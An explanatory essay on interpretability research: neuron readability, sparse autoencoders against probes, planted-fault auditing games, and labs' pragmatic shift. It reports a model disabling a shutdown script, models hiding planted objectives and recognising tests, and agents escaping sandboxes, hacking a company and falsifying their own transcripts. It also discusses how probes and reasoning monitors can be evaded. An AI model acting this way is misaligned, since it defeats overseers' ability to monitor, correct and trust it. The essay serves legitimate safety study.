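Most neurons are slightly active most of the time, and weak activations are harder to describe than strong ones, so whether a model's neurons count as readable depends on how much the weak activations matter. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers tried an activation function designed to make neurons more readable, and the share of neurons with a recognisable meaning rose from 35% to 60%. But they suspected that other features had moved into weak activations, which a later rescaling step made large enough for the model to use.

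Tigges and colleagues tested this by pruning a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small groups of neurons and a "router" sends each token to a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. By a common rule of thumb, a tenfold cut in training computation raises loss by about 12%, so this rise is equivalent to losing a little less than half the training computation. Using OpenAI's dictionary at a single layer of GPT-4 was equivalent to losing nine tenths. The comparison favors pruning, which keeps the exact values of the surviving neurons and does not explain them, but it still suggests that the strong activations carry most of what the model uses.

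An average rise in loss can hide large errors on a few tokens. If the normal loss is 2, a 2.9% rise could come from an extra 0.058 on every token, which is negligible, or from an extra 5.8 on one token in a hundred, where the probability of the right token would fall about 330-fold. Olah's main worry was about rarely active features, and a small average rise is weak reassurance about those.

The result also came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those not divided into experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, but the number rose. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share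 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models thus use a smaller share of their neurons but leave more of them to examine. Whether this makes the models easier to understand depends on whether a safety method needs a low share or a low number. A low share helps in checking whether a model relies on a few particular neurons, but explaining everything behind an answer would require accounting for all the neurons involved.

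The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% leaves out neurons that are always in use and that the researchers did not prune. With these included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. Either way, the model is sparser than most of the ordinary ones, so the correction weakens Goodfire's claim but does not overturn it.

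In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent tidiness came from the router. The neurons looked selective when tested only on tokens the router had sent them, but they looked almost as selective on groups of similar tokens formed by a standard sorting method. The group had not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on what the token is.

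### Thresholds, samples and kinds of text

Cammarata treats his percentages as rough. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are the same job. In the sets he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. He left the overall score out of a draft, then restored it because early readers felt lost without a number.

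Automatic tools can also make a neuron seem more complicated than it is. One tool described a neuron for the *Titanic* as having several unrelated jobs. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier text.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score. A neuron with a different, possibly unrelated, job for each sign counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles. This doesn't make the count wrong, but the 90% from 2026 can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023. The earlier figure came from another model, counted whole neurons and required a good numerical prediction, while the later one rests on judgements about relatedness.

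Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. Even if the figure of 2–4% not understood is taken at face value, that is between 66,000 and 130,000 poles, more than enough to contain a rare fault.

The choice of text may matter more than the thresholds. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but wanted to know which documents it was based on. People hope to use interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so familiar text is a modest test. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings known to confuse models, system prompts and attempts to get around safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The scrambled request for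 malware that defeated circuit tracing in 2025 would be a good addition to these tests.

Some established researchers were less impressed by the essay than many readers online, one of whom called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, thought it was little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to the news report on the essay. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because knowing a neuron's main function is a small part of knowing how the model works. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far.

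Goodfire also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. It sells interpretability tools and services to other companies, so it benefits when people believe that models are readable. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion, according to Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). But other researchers' results also support the case for neurons. Nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), all from Transluce and two also from Stanford, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of an autoencoder do. They traced circuits through neurons without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap's results agree with this.

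### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Part of the disagreement may come from studying different places in a model. Linda Linsefors, who has worked on the theory of computing with overlapping features, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Qwen3-32B, for example, the stream holds 5,120 numbers per token, and 1.6 million neurons write to it over 64 layers. Linsefors expects that if features also overlapped among the neurons, the interference would add up to too much noise.

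If Linsefors is right, both sides' findings can be correct because they concern different parts of the model. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 described the residual stream, where features may well overlap, while Cammarata's audit described the neurons. If neurons are readable, researchers would not need to untangle the MLP blocks first, which would save much of the computation that dictionaries need. But reading the neurons would not show what determines which information attention heads move, and most of that information is in the crowded residual stream.

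Researchers who can read a model's parts must still use them to explain what the model does. After describing every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model and tracing circuits through them, Transluce's researchers took the view that readable neurons did not explain complex behaviour. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests why. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons at once. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each made sense, but none of them contained the fact. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Someone with a correct description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to combine about 286,000 active ones for each token.

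## Tests of whether looking inside beats simpler methods

Descriptions of a model's parts make it safer only if they help somebody do a job better, such as catching a dangerous request or finding a hidden fault. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, doubted that they would help in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He disagreed with most of the 20 possible benefits that Nanda had listed. His general objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it".

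One item on the list was predicting how future models will behave. Nanda's example was induction heads, whose sudden appearance shows that models can gain abilities quickly during training. Segerie pointed out that anyone could see the same jump by regularly testing whether a model can copy a random sequence, and that the heads only explained it afterwards. He was particularly sceptical about detecting deception. A model might have no deceptive plans until it had an opportunity to use them, so an earlier inspection would find nothing. A feature connected with lying is also ambiguous, because a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without lying.

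Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, thought this was the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind was keen to try practical tasks anyway. He didn't necessarily expect interpretability to win, but thought a practical task "keeps you honest", because researchers who misunderstand the model will fail at it.

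About a year and a half later, Segerie reviewed his own post and gave each claim a rough probability. He still thought the general objection was basically right, but put it in his "unsure" category of 30–70%. He could not name a mechanistic technique that did better than ordinary methods on a realistic task. But sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he withdrew his warning that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish. He also softened his claim that auditing models for deception through interpretability was "out of reach", saying only that such audits were currently much simpler without interpretability.

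### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah and Nanda, tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text intended to get around the model's safeguards. Some harmless ones contained dangerous text but only asked the model to count the words in it.

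The team trained its classifiers on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones from other collections. The test examples used different disguises, such as new jailbreaks or a harmless instruction to repeat a dangerous text in capitals.

One classifier was a linear probe on the model's activations. Another used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The team expected the dictionary-based classifier to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

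Instead, the linear probe did better on unfamiliar data than the dictionary items did. The team measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single dictionary item could fit even the training examples. About 20 items together fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

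Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. The team's linear probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. Its score on familiar data hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the loss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in artificial data whose true features were known, where three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features.

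A linear probe also has an easier task than an autoencoder. Training the probe adjusts a single direction to separate examples labelled harmful from the rest. An autoencoder trains without labels and has to divide its dictionary among everything that occurs in the text, most of which has nothing to do with harm.

If the most useful direction is an equal blend of 20 features, all at right angles to one another, the cosine of the angle between that direction and any single feature is only 1/√20, or about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. Five features together reach √(5/20), or 0.5. All 20 would match perfectly, but only if the dictionary contained them all and the training examples were good enough to pick them out. A probe can learn the whole blend directly. Smith and colleagues did not know whether harmful intent is such a blend or whether their dictionary had failed to learn the right features,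 and guessed that both played a part.

Both classifiers use activations, so the result is evidence against dictionaries more than against looking inside the model. The team thought linear probes could provide monitoring that takes little compute for advanced models. But a probe with a score of 0.999 doesn't explain how the model recognises harm, so its success is a weak argument for reverse engineering. After this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team made its research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

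### A wider search for an advantage

Harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence logically follows from another. They looked for an advantage where they expected a dictionary to help most: with few training examples, a rare category, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

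Reporting the best test score among many classifiers tends to favour whichever method has the most versions. To avoid this, the researchers picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and measured it on another, first with only ordinary methods available and then with autoencoder probes added. Under normal conditions, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also produced no meaningful gain when training data was limited or one category was rare. For wrong labels and changed data, the researchers compared the autoencoder directly with an ordinary probe and again found no overall advantage.

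A dictionary item can have a good label and still fail in ways the label doesn't indicate. One item, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a better baseline. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that combined information from every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that when both methods used only the last token, the autoencoder beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the autoencoder use all the tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the baseline could also use all the tokens, the figure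 fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the autoencoder's wins had depended on an unequal comparison.

These experiments start with labels that somebody believes are correct. A dictionary can be more useful to someone who does not yet know what to look for. Smith and colleagues found a dictionary item for question marks that separated their harmful and harmless requests very well. They then saw that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this difference before comparing the classifiers, which probably helped the linear probe, because it might otherwise have learned to look for question marks.

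Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found wrong labels in an established collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One dictionary item seemed to detect bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. On the mislabelled sentences, the item did considerably better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have led them to the errors, so the dictionary was convenient but they had not needed it.

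Segerie's review mentions a study in which researchers examined the internal concepts of AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught some of them to skilled players, who found them useful. This discovery would have been harder to make with labels, because nobody could have labelled examples of a concept that no person had yet thought of. Segerie admired the work but regarded it as closer to a very detailed study of behaviour, guided by some analysis of the internals.

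### Steering compared with asking

Dictionary features can also steer a model, though the obvious alternative is to ask it for what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering with 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. For steering, a language model gave each reply three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Any zero makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores badly.

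| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

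Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor descriptions of features caused much of its original deficit. But a method that only counted words scored 0.914. An AI system had written the examples of each concept, and the words it chose were strong clues to the concept, so this is a fairly easy test of detection.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. This fits the common caution that a model may not use the information a probe can detect in it. Wu and colleagues also developed a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering, but it scored 0.543 on steering, well behind prompting.

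In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to topics that users had assigned to posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They kept the 50 best matches in each set and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With this selection and tuning, autoencoders came close to the original LoRA score but still trailed prompting. The improvement shows that choosing better features matters, though it was measured on features selected for being good matches. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

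Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting is the better way to get a poem about baseball. But prompting relies on the model's cooperation, which people doubt when they suspect deception. Anthropic's researchers used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, and a prompt might not have had the same effect.

### Searching for planted faults

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game came closer to the problem of deception. Researchers planted in a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the way it earned rewards, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then searched for the objective, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three found it.

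This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but not how much internal tools contributed. The research behind the game also used two techniques that need no access to activations. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in the other, it continues plain text outside the usual chat format. Both can bring out information that the model has learned to hide in ordinary answers. However, in a separate 2025 game, teams tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough.

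A team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start fresh each time. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 faults, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

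With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Success rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, a version of the plain-text technique in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. The next two tools, also black-box, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper model, these techniques did no better than chat. Their advantage came from the variety of prompts as much as from the techniques themselves, and a similar effort might improve some internal tools.

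The internal tools helped only with some models. When the researchers had planted a fault through documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods to discourage confession, the tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Steering a model towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%, partly because the investigator wasted time on faults that the steered models confessed to but did not have.

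Even accurate evidence did not always help. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the inputs and outputs of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

One reason simple questioning can work so well is that a model may explain itself honestly. *Pando* (2026) examines this possibility. Its researchers trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules and varied whether the models explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every internal method. This result is useful for ordinary models, but an auditor cannot count on a deceptive model to explain itself truthfully.

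Whether internal tools help also depends on the kind of fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as a tendency to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tried helped the auditor find biases about race, but honesty steering made biases about age harder to find. Auditing by chat alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

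### Why planted faults may mislead

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but planting can leave traces that natural faults lack. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The agent identified the subject significantly more accurately than it could by prompting, which is a success for looking inside. But the change was narrow, and the agent could examine a copy of the model from before the change. A fault that emerged gradually during general training might be spread more widely through the model, with no clearly unaffected earlier version for comparison.

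The way researchers plant faults can also favor black-box tools. The plain-text technique found up to 87% of the faults planted through documents, which is unsurprising because continuing a document resembles the training that created the fault. It helped much less with faults planted through example conversations.

Planting faults carelessly can also make internal tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that did less damage to their other abilities. They then applied the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model directly into words. Its ability to recover the hidden rules improved most in the models that had regained the most general ability. Among the medical models, a similar tool found more evidence of racial bias in better-preserved models, but less evidence of gender bias. These are correlations,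 but they give reason to doubt that artificial faults consistently favour either internal tools or simpler methods.

### One safeguard among several

In 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but should be one of several safeguards. The experiments give some support to the first claim. Tools for looking inside models often missed faults that researchers knew were there, and a real auditor would not know whether a model had any faults.

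The second part depends on whether different methods miss different things. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 50%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss only 10%. If the internal check catches only models that the tests have already caught, the two together still miss 20%. Extra checks also add false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest models, two independent checks flag nearly 10%. AuditBench provides no evidence about how often honest models are flagged, because all 56 of its models had a planted fault.

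Internal checks don't rely on a deceptive model's answers, so there is some reason to hope that they miss different cases than questioning does. An internal tool could therefore do worse on average and still be useful for the few models whose answers reveal no problem.

The benchmark offers only weak evidence that this happens. One group of models was biased against regulating AI, and the investigator noticed the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. Adding an autoencoder raised the total to eight, and another internal tool, which describes activations in words, raised it to 14. But two black-box tools reached 15. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped to uncover that. Having the model write the user's messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked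 there.

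## What laboratories use and where they have moved their effort

Planted faults substitute for real ones, and most people who deal with real ones work at AI companies. They can examine the internals of models that are closed to outsiders, and some of them spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as their main goal.

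### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that over the previous year it had stopped seeking a complete account of neural networks. The team now looks for problems whose solution would help advanced AI go well, and accepts any method that solves them.

They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Dictionaries of features still reconstructed activations with large errors, which showed "no signs of going away". When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small, so the experiment gives a misleading answer. Most existing methods also work badly on large models that reason at length and use tools, which now produce the behaviour that matters most. But those models had become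 much more worth studying, because they sometimes cheated on their tasks or noticed that they were being tested, which earlier models did not do.

The team measures progress with what it calls proxy tasks. Researchers first choose an aim that matters for future models, such as finding hidden goals in them. Because those models don't exist yet, the researchers choose a task on a current model that should track progress toward the aim. For hidden goals, the task can be an auditing game like the one Anthropic ran in 2025. In another task, every training example contains a misleading cue, and researchers must stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the original aim.

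Nanda and colleagues thought this would have saved them time on sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They had judged the autoencoders by reconstruction error, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error would let anyone do. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, they felt they learned little about whether dictionaries could make activations readable. They learned far more from practical tasks, including the test on harmful requests in which a plain probe did best. They still recommend autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, autoencoders revealed a set of features that indicate whether a model knows facts about the person or thing it is reading about.

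They also advise trying the simplest method first, even if it ignores the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. These interpretability specialists explained the behaviour without examining the model's activations, but they might have taken much longer without the written reasoning, which gave them the explanation to test.

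Critics object that a proxy task can stop measuring progress toward its goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues themselves gave the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could pass every test but miss a careful liar. They told researchers to keep looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their essay, asks who should do this, when and how. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that a field that keeps only methods that beat a baseline will lose those that produce understanding but no immediate gain. Nanda and colleagues would partly disagree, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For instance, researchers can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people, then make the change to test the prediction.

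### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. Anthropic described what the researchers did next in the system card, the safety report it published with the model, and *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises that work.

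The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent its awareness of being tested. They found some of these simply by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". When they steered the model away from such directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, although the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the model.

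The highest figures are hard to attribute to luck. A model that misbehaves 8% of the time would pass all 100 independent scenarios only about once in 4,000 attempts. The lower figures are much weaker evidence, since a model that misbehaves 2% of the time would pass all 100 about 13% of the time.

The random directions are also an imperfect comparison, because a direction that separates fiction from reality may change more than the model's awareness of tests. Nanda and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with such work. They report that several directions completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but did not make it misbehave. The model may still have recognised the tests without writing about them, or recognising them may have been only part of the reason it behaved well.

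DeepMind and Anthropic interpreted the result differently. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the model had chosen the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and pointed out that even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. The experiment supports both readings equally well. Either way, steering revealed that the zero rate a company would have published depended partly on the model knowing it was in a test.

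Simple steering was enough for the project, despite the effort researchers had put into sparse autoencoders. The best direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues did not count the project as mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was an application rather than an explanation, but they thought it needed people used to working with activations.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

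Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued the field's most ambitious goal, a full understanding of models, since 2021. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that this was no longer the team's primary focus. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new work describing models' thinking at higher levels than single components.

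That period ends between June 2027 and June 2028, counting from the announcement. This is close to Anthropic's earlier target of 2027 for reliably detecting most model problems, and well before the early 2030s, when Amodei expected a dependable scan of advanced models. A method that won't be ready until 2032 no longer fits the team's main purpose, even if it might eventually work well.

One reason for the change is that the company has real incidents to explain. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during such incidents and what in its situation led to them. The team has put a lot of work into these investigations, and also wants to predict how future training will affect a model's behaviour.

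### Written reasoning that reveals less

The other urgent reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a worse guide to its thinking. Developers have relied on reading it because doing so is easy and often informative, as it was in DeepMind's investigation of the shutdown script. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

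Written reasoning that looks harmless is weaker evidence of a model's good intentions than it used to be, because a model that can solve a problem silently can also plan something silently. These findings don't show that either model hides its thoughts, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

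An incident in July 2026 showed that written reasoning can be useful and that investigators depend on it. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time.

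METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had expected the transcripts to be scored and had researched how to falsify them. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's own 51-page report didn't contain them either. The investigators couldn't have examined the main model anyway, because OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers didn't have access to it. This is one case, but it was a real incident in which a group of AI agents did serious damage, and the published investigation relied entirely on their behaviour and their own words. The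 public record does not show whether activations would have explained more.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers can study a model's activations without relying on what it writes, but each activation is a long list of numbers. Anthropic's researchers can now train a model to describe such a list in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is built from two copies of the model under study.

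1. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation from a middle or late layer in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only those paragraphs and tries to calculate the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

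This method describes an activation in sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder works on the same principle but uses items from a fixed dictionary. A good reconstruction means the text contained much of the information in the activation. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward does not require the text to make sense, so in principle the two copies could invent a private code. The researchers discouraged this by first training both on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and by penalising the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting point. The score then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size took several times as much training.

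The method helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The translated activations suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a Russian speaker despite the English. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The team could check that explanation by reading the data, so it does not rest on the translated activations alone.

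The researchers also tested whether the translations were related to the model's behavior. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the translation of its activation, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited translations back into activations. Adding the difference between these to the model's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time and sometimes with odd results.

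The main weakness of the translations is that they contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might produce the name of a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually have the right theme even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the translations for repeated themes and check anything important by other means. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is hard to check, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The best evidence they could offer was that the translations mentioned testing more often during real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they had made the tests more realistic.

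Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving practical, though a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these translation tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that sometimes invents details can still be useful if an alarm only leads someone to look more closely. A primary defence must also be reliable when it raises no alarm, and a translation that loses 20 to 40% of the variation in an activation may have lost the part that mattered.

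Models might also learn to avoid such monitors. Henry mentions experiments in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. Anthropic controls the training of its own models, so it must avoid rewarding them for activations that the monitors misread.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, gets words out of activations with less compute. It lists, as tokens, the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", for example, a good reading from the middle layers would include "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

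The older logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it were already in the form that the last layer produces. This often gives poor results, because the layers in between still have work to do. The J-lens estimates what they will do. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which records how much each number in a later result changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. Researchers calculate it by working backwards through the network, much as training does. They repeat this at a large number of token positions and take the average:

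$$\bar{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\ell,i}} ,$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $y$ is the later result that determines the model's scores for tokens. Multiplying a new activation by $\bar{J}_\ell$ shows which tokens such an activation tends to make more likely. The researchers calculate the average once for each layer, after which every reading takes a single multiplication.

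A few bad values can easily spoil an average. If three positions give sensitivities of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the link between one part of an activation and the word "Texas", their average is 1.0. If a fourth, very noisy position gives −9, the average falls to −1.5, and the lens output indicates that the activation makes "Texas" less likely.

Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey sorted the activations at each layer into groups of similar ones and calculated a Jacobian for each group. They then combined the groups using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. They also changed how they work backwards through the network and filtered out irrelevant tokens. In their tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

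The result is still one fixed multiplication per layer, so it describes an activation's usual effect, which may differ from its effect in an unusual situation. The lens also outputs only single tokens, so a list such as "test", "fake" and "grade" might mean that the model represents its situation as a possible test, or that it is processing a school report. Translating activations into sentences can make that difference clear, but the translations are sometimes made up.

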